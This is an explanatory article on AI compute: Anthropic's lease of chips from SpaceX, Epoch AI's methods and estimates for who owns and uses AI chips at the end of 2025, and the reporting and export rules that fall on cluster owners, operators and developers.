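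| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | $37 billion at the full rate | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

At the full rate, Anthropic's yearly fee to SpaceX is more than the other three minimums combined, and it comes with the weakest protection. Three months at that rate would cost $9.3 billion, compared with the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace the capacity.

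Anthropic might not find replacement compute if the lease ended. It says in its IPO filing that it lacks the compute to meet customer demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This shortage favours SpaceX, which has the chips. SpaceX would still be paid during the notice period and could use that time to find another customer, but Anthropic would have to find other compute while its customers waited.

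But SpaceX would have trouble too. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX's claim that it could easily redeploy the capacity was more convincing in June, when the fee was $1.25 billion a month. Reflection AI pays about a twentieth of what Anthropic will owe from December, and few companies could take on the whole amount. SpaceX also has to keep paying for the chips it leases.

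Anthropic has written software that spreads its workloads across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and inference is easier to move than a large training run. Its least secure contract, with SpaceX, is mainly for inference, at least initially, so Anthropic could move that work most easily if it had capacity elsewhere.

Long contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft give Anthropic more security, but they also commit it to payments it would still owe if demand for its models fell. It can't avoid about 80% of the $518 billion in the draft prospectus by cancelling or using less. Anthropic warns investors that these three companies are its investors, suppliers, resellers and competitors, and that their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also warns that they could hurt its business by curtailing its compute or raising the price.

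#### What a landlord can see

A cloud company has to know how many chips a tenant is using in order to bill for them, and it can measure their power use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, which looks different from chips answering customers' requests, so the operator can often tell that one is under way without reading the tenant's data. Encryption and contract terms can limit what else the operator's staff may see. Even so, SpaceX, which is developing Grok at the same site, could learn a good deal about when Anthropic is short of capacity and when it is expanding.

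Such knowledge may be more useful to a competitor than the power to cut off a tenant's access. A landlord that shut out a paying tenant in breach of contract could face a claim for enormous damages and lose the trust of its other tenants. But a tenant such as Anthropic or OpenAI would need the chips immediately, and a court might take a year or two to award it money instead.

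## Estimating who owns compute and who uses it

SpaceX and Anthropic know how many chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX, but outsiders have to estimate such numbers, and each of their methods misses a good deal. Researchers estimate who owns chips either by listing every large cluster they can find or by dividing chip makers' sales among the buyers. They estimate who uses the chips from each AI developer's power capacity, spending and data centres.

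### Counting known clusters

Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues compiled the list of clusters used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025. They included systems that contained AI chips, stood on a single campus, and had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI cluster at the time. They searched the web, company announcements and existing lists such as the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that relies on voluntary submissions. For each system they looked for the number and type of chips, the owner, the location and the date it started running. They found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and another 225 from earlier years.

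Companies' share of the total computing power of these clusters rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. At the start of 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and more than 50 times the computing power. According to Epoch AI, which maintains the list, the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold.

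The list covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute as of March 2025, but it includes about half of the clusters used in the 25 largest known training runs. It covers Google's TPUs poorly because Google rarely publicises where it installs them.

Pilz and his colleagues think the overall distribution is still broadly representative, but the missing clusters could change the 80% figure for private ownership. If the list contains 15% of the world's AI compute and a fifth of that is public, the listed public clusters hold 3% of the world total. The private share of all compute would then be 80% if public and private clusters are equally likely to be missing, but 97% if the list already includes every public cluster. Government laboratories often announce their machines, so the true private share may well be above 80%. But the size threshold excludes small clusters (by March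 2025, those below about 2,000 H100s), and universities probably own many of them.

The list is also less reliable on which company owns a cluster. For a planned site in North Dakota, it gives the owner as Applied Digital, which is constructing the buildings, but the tenant will be CoreWeave, which normally buys its own chips. For a planned site near Atlanta, it gives OpenAI and Microsoft together, though OpenAI owns almost none of the hardware it uses. Such entries don't affect the private-sector share, since all of these companies are in the private sector, but they would distort a ranking of owners.

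### Dividing chip sales among buyers

Many clusters are never announced, but Nvidia has to report its revenue to investors. Epoch AI's Chip Owners data therefore starts with chip makers' sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers estimate how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from its revenue and average prices, and then work out who bought them.

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its customers' purchases, so this takes several steps. For Meta, they are roughly as follows:

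1. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia estimated the largest buyers' purchases in 2024. Their figures put Meta at about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue.
2. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data-centre products. If Meta bought nothing else, its share of data-centre revenue was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%.
3. The researchers compared this with Meta's capital spending. At a constant 11%, the part of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which seemed unlikely during a rush to build AI data centres. They raised Meta's share to about 13%.
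4. They checked that all the hyperscalers' shares together matched Nvidia's own statements. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud companies, a group that probably excludes Meta.
5. They adjusted for discounts. Hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less than smaller cloud companies, so they get more chips for their money.

If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

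(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If buyers with half the market get a 10% discount, their share of chips is about 6% higher than their share of revenue (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

Ownership of other chips is simpler to estimate. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies as a group. It estimates xAI's compute from the capacity of the company's data centres instead of from sales.

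CoreWeave's filings allow a more direct estimate. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip, almost exactly what Epoch AI would expect for an H100 and its share of the server and other equipment. Epoch AI used CoreWeave's later power figures to estimate its fleet during 2025, and calculated that it should have earned about $4.9 billion that year. It earned $5.1 billion, which supports the method, though few owners disclose as much as CoreWeave does.

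### What the sales data show

The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google was the largest owner, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of those to TPUs, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

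The estimated share depends on how chips are counted. Epoch AI's earlier version put the five companies at about two-thirds, up from around 60%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the researchers removed about a million H100e of Oracle's chips that they had also counted under "Other". Removing a million from a total of 21 million would raise a 68% share to 71%, so this correction may explain most of the difference between the versions.

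In principle, sales data cover far more of the world's compute than a list of clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the chips it tracks, from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. It leaves out the much smaller number of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. But it is harder to identify who owns the chips than to count them. Epoch AI can't break down in detail who owns about a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips, though many of these owners are small cloud companies.

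The amount of smuggled compute is especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls. By its median estimate, Chinese customers had officially bought only 400,000 H100e of Nvidia compute since 2022. The dataset has listed smuggled chips as a separate category since the end of April 2026.

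Estimates of chip numbers based on revenue can also be wrong. Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and sells them to Google, but doesn't publish how many it sells, so Epoch AI has to assume a profit margin to estimate the number from Broadcom's revenue. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its sales data describes a revision that lowered the assumed margin for recent years from 50–70% to 50–65%, with a larger cut for 2023. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36%, because the new figures implied that Google had switched to more advanced chips sooner.

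### The lag between sale and installation

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, but many of those chips weren't running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. That firm still has to build and ship the servers, and then the data centre has to install them and connect them to power.

There is little direct evidence of how long new chips take to come into use. In early 2025, CoreWeave reported about three months between taking delivery of hardware and earning money from it. By the end of the year, it was putting new chips to work within weeks of getting access to a finished data centre. Technical problems can make the wait much longer. Many of Nvidia's GB200 systems sat unused for months in early 2025 because their racks overheated.

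Sales are growing so fast that a delay of a few months between sale and installation makes a big difference to estimates of running compute. If chips take one quarter to install, the compute running at the end of 2025 was what manufacturers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e according to Epoch AI. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million.

Using one lag for every chip can also be misleading. In an extreme hypothetical case, two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest go straight into service. If cumulative sales have tripled in a year to 20 million chips, then all 6.7 million sold before that year are running, along with a third of the 13.3 million sold during it, for a total of 11.1 million. An analyst who applied the typical one-year wait to every chip would get 6.7 million.

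### What five developers used at the end of 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI released its Chip Users estimates for five US developers. Epoch AI (2026) believes these developers had the most compute in the world, but says it chose them largely because it knows the US industry best. It hasn't yet estimated use by Chinese developers. "Use" here means that a developer has working chips available for research, training or inference, even if some are idle.

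Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025. The researchers ran each calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. The median is the middle result, and the interval contains 90% of the results.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
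| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Sum of the medians | 6,127,000 | |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million installed. This is a fairer comparison than the 31% share of the 20 million sold, because the table includes only working chips.

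If only 12 million were installed, the five developers' 6.1 million would be 51% of the total. But a longer lag would also mean Google and Meta had fewer chips running. With the lowest operational shares in Epoch AI's ranges for those two companies, the five developers' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. So the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute under either lag. The rest went to other developers, to companies running openly available models, and to uses such as recommending posts and generating video.

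### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later, and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into chip counts, Epoch AI needs to know what the power figures include and which chips OpenAI was using.

Epoch AI assumes that the figure most likely refers to IT power, the maximum draw of the chips, servers and network, excluding cooling and other building systems. It also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year roughly matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after allowing for installation time. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so older chips stay in its fleet as it adds new ones.

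An H100 with its share of the other IT equipment needs about 1,453 watts, and a GB200 needs about 2,090. In Epoch AI's simplified version of OpenAI's fleet, there are 148 H100-generation chips for every 100 of the GB200 generation. The conversion then goes as follows:

- 148 H100s draw 215 kilowatts and count as 148 H100e.
- 100 GB200s draw 209 kilowatts and count as 253 H100e.
- Together, that is 401 H100e for 424 kilowatts, or about 945 H100e per megawatt.
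- 1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e.

The full model includes some older A100s, which do less work per watt, and its median is 1.74 million. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would support about 1.3 million H100e if it had only H100s, and about 2.3 million if it had only GB200s. Because newer chips do more work per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew roughly 17-fold in two years while its power capacity grew less than tenfold.

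Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figure covers whole facilities. The IT equipment would then have used that figure divided by 1.1 to 1.7, depending on how efficient the buildings were. At 1.7, OpenAI would have had only about a million H100e.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the power-based estimate of its compute. The company reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divided it by likely rental prices to get 1.64 million H100e. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, though their ranges overlap.

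### Estimates for Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Anthropic's figure relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest powered Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 977. This gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%, so its accuracy depends mainly on OpenAI's power estimate.

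Spending suggests a bigger gap between the two developers than power does. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. Project Rainier supports the memo's higher figure. Its Indiana campus had roughly 500,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that a second Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

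The two companies' totals also don't cover quite the same things. Epoch AI includes the compute that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in 2025, because OpenAI didn't pay for it. Including that compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its parent company has announced how many chips it installed. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips of the H100 generation and 30,000 newer ones, together equivalent to 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to another 278,000. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented chips, for a total of 615,000. Its median estimate is slightly higher, at 635,000, because it also allows a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second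 phase was already running. SpaceX had not yet started renting Colossus to Anthropic at that point.

### Meta's 2.3 million owned and 1 million used

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), used about 1 million. It is tempting to conclude that the lab gets 43% of Meta's chips. The steps behind the estimate show why that would be wrong:

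| Step | Median, H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips Meta owned (1.84 million Nvidia, 0.46 million AMD) | 2,310,000 |
| Owned chips that were running (74%) | 1,720,000 |
| MSL's share of the running chips (52%) | 892,000 |
| Rented chips, all assigned to MSL | 91,000 |
| MSL's total | 996,000 |

Each row is the median of many simulated results, so the rows don't multiply or add exactly.

About 600,000 of the chips Meta owned were not yet running, so no team could use them. MSL's total includes chips that Meta rented. MSL's share of the owned chips that were running was 52%.

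Epoch AI chose the 52% as an input. Meta's managers know how its chips are divided between frontier AI and the recommender systems that select posts and advertisements, because they assign the quotas, but Meta doesn't publish the split. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips Meta added that year to MSL. Epoch AI settled on a range of 33% to 80%, which it calls "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

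Meta said that most of its capital spending in 2025 would support its core business, but frontier AI could still have received most of its AI spending. Suppose 70% of capital spending was for AI and 51% was for the core business. If the 30% not spent on AI all went to the core business, then AI for the core business made up the other 21%. That would be 30% of the AI spending, leaving 70% for frontier AI. Frontier AI's share would be smaller if the core business received much more than 51% of capital spending.

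Rented chips are nearly as hard to estimate. Meta had signed cloud deals worth perhaps $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but most of the capacity wasn't ready at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's accounts give a clue. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers provided more than 10% of its revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at a rate of at most about $800 million a year, a third of what the full contract would cost. For all of Meta's cloud suppliers together, Epoch AI assumes about $1.06 billion a year:

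$1.06 billion ÷ ($1.34 per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 90,000 H100e

It allows a 25% chance that none of this capacity was running yet.

### Google's cloud and OpenAI's research

Google's case is similar to Meta's but more complicated, because Google also rents chips to other companies. It owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were running. Its chief financial officer said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. She didn't say whether she was measuring power, money or computing speed.

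DeepMind's models run in both halves. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers such as Anthropic, but it also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for businesses. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and Gemini's consumer products, along with advertising, search and other services. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

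0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That is about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI says both percentages involve significant guesswork. It reasons that Gemini probably used less compute for business customers than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models did, which limits DeepMind's share of the cloud half. For the internal half, it looks at a line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that is mainly shared AI research. That line came to almost $17 billion in 2025, compared with about $19 billion for all of OpenAI's research and development, and Google pays much less per chip because it uses its own. SemiAnalysis has estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute. If that were right, training and Gemini's consumer products together could use the whole internal half, leaving nothing for advertising or search.

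OpenAI has no older business competing for its chips, so it splits them between research and inference. Reported spending suggests that each took roughly half of its compute in 2025, or nearly 900,000 H100e at the end of the year. Research had a larger share in 2024, though Denain and Wu found that most of that went to experiments, not final training runs.

Very little of the compute in these totals may therefore be training a model for release at any given time. If final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, as they did in 2024, and research took half of its compute, final runs would have used about 5% of the total. That is an average, and OpenAI could have used a far larger share of its fleet for final runs for a few weeks and almost none at other times.

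### Which rankings the intervals support

OpenAI has the highest median compute estimate, but Google DeepMind could easily have had more. The other comparisons are more certain. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, that Meta's lab was probably not first, and that SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

The intervals allow a rough check on these claims. The probabilities below treat each estimate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with errors that are independent of one another:

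| Comparison at the end of 2025 | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had more than Google DeepMind | 60% |
| Google DeepMind had more than Anthropic | 80% |
| OpenAI had more than Anthropic | 90% |
| OpenAI had more than Meta's lab | 95% |
| Anthropic had more than Meta's lab | 70% |
| Meta's lab had more than SpaceXAI | 95% |

Only the last comparison and OpenAI's leads over Anthropic and Meta's lab look reliable, even though the intervals overlap in all three cases. The order of DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's lab is much less certain.

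The errors are correlated. A longer installation lag would lower the estimates for both Google and Meta, so their order is somewhat more certain than it appears from their separate intervals. Estimates for owners also share errors. Epoch AI points out that if it has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has overestimated every buyer's chips, which may not change who has more. It also has evidence outside the model that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, since OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by then.

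Some mistakes would affect only one company. If Meta gave its frontier lab 75% of its working chips, the lab would have had about 1.4 million H100e, more than the median estimate for Anthropic. A statement from Meta on how it divides its chips internally would probably improve the ranking more than further work on Nvidia's sales.

### What has changed since

Epoch AI has updated several of its datasets since September. Its *AI chips* page, which lists its work on the subject up to 24 November 2026, includes revised sales data and a new dataset of chip imports, but no new estimates for the five developers. The existing estimates, for the end of 2025, are already well out of date.

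SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of these remained available to SpaceXAI after the first rental to Anthropic. That is nearly twice what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, but SpaceX has since agreed to rent capacity to Google and others. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic was due to spend almost as much on compute in the second quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025.

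Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100 equivalents. The third-quarter shipments alone were more than half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Epoch AI can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU. In April it expected Anthropic to buy 10% to 20% of the year's production. But Anthropic is leasing hardware from Broadcom's line, so a leasing company may own some of those chips.

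The import data measure where chips are, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The US figure isn't comparable with the 71% that the five hyperscalers owned, because those companies also have data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

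Epoch AI has also started to measure inference capacity separately, accounting for the memory and networking that H100e leaves out. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Two companies with the same number of H100e could therefore serve considerably different numbers of customers.

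## Which legal duties fall on owners, operators and developers

Researchers have to estimate who owns and uses AI compute partly because few laws make companies disclose it. Governments have written or proposed rules for whoever has a large cluster and for the company that runs it for others, but most rules now in force apply to the developer that trains the model. Meta fills all these roles on Prometheus, so it would have to comply whichever party a rule covered. When Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's chips, Amazon has the owner's duties and Anthropic has the developer's.

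The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Cluster operators and developers | 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters; 10²⁶ operations and $100 million for models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
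| US remote-access rule | Exporters, and owners or operators of data centres abroad | Roughly 750 H100s' worth of compute for one restricted customer | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| US Remote Access Security Act | Those who give foreign users remote access | Left to the Commerce Department | Through the House, not the Senate |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers | 10²⁵ operations | Applicable since August 2025 |
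| California SB 53 | Developers | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Owners: reporting that a cluster exists

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network running at over 100 gigabits per second, and could together in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The report had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing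 power.

The order's phrase "acquire, develop, or possess" could cover several parties at once. The Valor fund acquired chips that xAI then ran, so both might have had to report the same machines. At Abilene, Oracle acquired the chips, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI, which rents them, would count as possessing the cluster. Nobody had to name the tenants, so even from a complete set of reports the government would have learned where the big machines were, but not who was training what on them. That information had to come from developers, who had a separate duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the security of those runs and the results of safety tests.

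In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would notify Commerce of any qualifying cluster or training run planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The proposal also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second.

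*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished that November. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

Other governments may ask for similar information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

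### Operators: knowing the customer

Companies that rent out chips must know their customers at least well enough to bill them, so regulators have tried to make these companies verify customers' identities. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose such rules for US cloud companies. The rules would have required the companies to make their foreign resellers verify each foreign customer's identity and record its payment method and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model.

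Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, a model would count as large only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and the cluster could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Cloud companies would not have had to report a foreign customer that trained the same model more slowly on a smaller cluster. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, including checks on cloud companies' foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without finalising them.

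California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have gone further by covering American customers too. If a customer rented enough compute to train a model above the bill's threshold, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was and whether it planned to train such a model. Operators can already cut off tenants in practice, but the bill would have legally required them to be able to shut down everything that customer was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which California enacted a year later, imposes no duties on cluster operators.

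#### The November 2026 rule

The operator rule that did take effect is an export control. US rules had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company that has its headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another restricted country.

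Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 bits (1,979 × 8) or 16 bits (989 × 16). The limit is therefore about 758 H100s; The Vanguard USA reports that TechCrunch calculated 750. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

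Suppose a data centre in Malaysia lawfully installed 5,000 H100s in 2025 and rented them to local firms. To rent 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen, it would now need authorisation from BIS, because it would be providing 15.8 million TPP, even though no chip would leave the data centre. Renting out 700 chips would keep it below the limit, at 11.1 million. It couldn't avoid the rule by providing 400 chips at each of two linked sites, because BIS would add the two together, for a total of 12.7 million.

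The data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the change must get that authorisation. Operators also have to check who owns their customers, because a supplier needs evidence that it isn't helping a restricted company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers a customer that is not itself restricted but trains or provides models for a company that is. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

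The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts or products, so an operator may have to find out what a customer is running as well as who the customer is. The licence requirement applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States.

US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would deal with that more directly by letting Commerce control remote access, which it defines as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still a proposal in mid-November, when Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Nvidia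 had been warning customers about it.

Another bill may pass first. An updated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

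All these measures concern foreign customers. None would make Amazon report what Anthropic trains on its chips.

### Developers: duties that follow the model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models trained with less computation if they do pose such risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

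The security duty covers the model's "physical infrastructure". A developer that owns its cluster can comply by guarding the building, but one that rents has to get that protection through its contract with the landlord. The Act holds the developer responsible either way. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

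California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. These companies must publish a report on each such model before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

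New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 is also aimed at developers.

Congress could still override the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI systems, in exchange for federal duties on large frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these developers would have had to hire licensed outside auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Each violation could have cost them $1 million per day.

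Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. Her revised outline for the FRONTIER Act, a bill she and Obernolte introduced, would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

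None of the laws now in force for developers depends on who owns the chips. If a fund owns a cluster, a cloud company runs it and a lab uses it to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, only the lab is a frontier developer under California law.

### Two clusters and one model

Meta's clusters show how much a threshold depends on the way one counts. The executive order did not specify a numerical precision, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out, and an H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit. Nvidia also advertises speeds that are twice as high again, which the chip reaches only when half the numbers in one of the tables it multiplies are zeros in a regular pattern. This is called sparsity. The table gives peak operations per second for the H100 cluster of the kind that trained Llama 3, for the one in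 the five emptied data centres, and for an average building in the larger cluster:

| Cluster | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 chips | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 25,800 chips (one of the five buildings) | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.02 × 10²⁰ |
| 129,000 chips | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 5.1 × 10²⁰ |

The 24,576-chip cluster is below the 10²⁰ threshold on every count, though only just on the highest, while the 129,000-chip cluster is above it on every count if it is one cluster. But the order covered only machines in "a single datacenter". If each of Meta's five buildings was a separate data centre, then none reached the threshold when counted without sparsity, and Meta could have linked 129,000 chips without having to report them.

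The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have resolved most of these ambiguities. It excluded sparsity and dropped the single-site condition, so the five buildings would have counted together. It didn't specify the numerical precision, so the threshold could have been about 50,500 H100s for 8-bit arithmetic or 101,000 for 16-bit.

The main training phase of the largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold but only 38% of the 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws and the executive order's rule for models. Later fine-tuning would count too, but Meta would have had to use more than one and a half times as much computation on it as on the main phase to reach 10²⁶.

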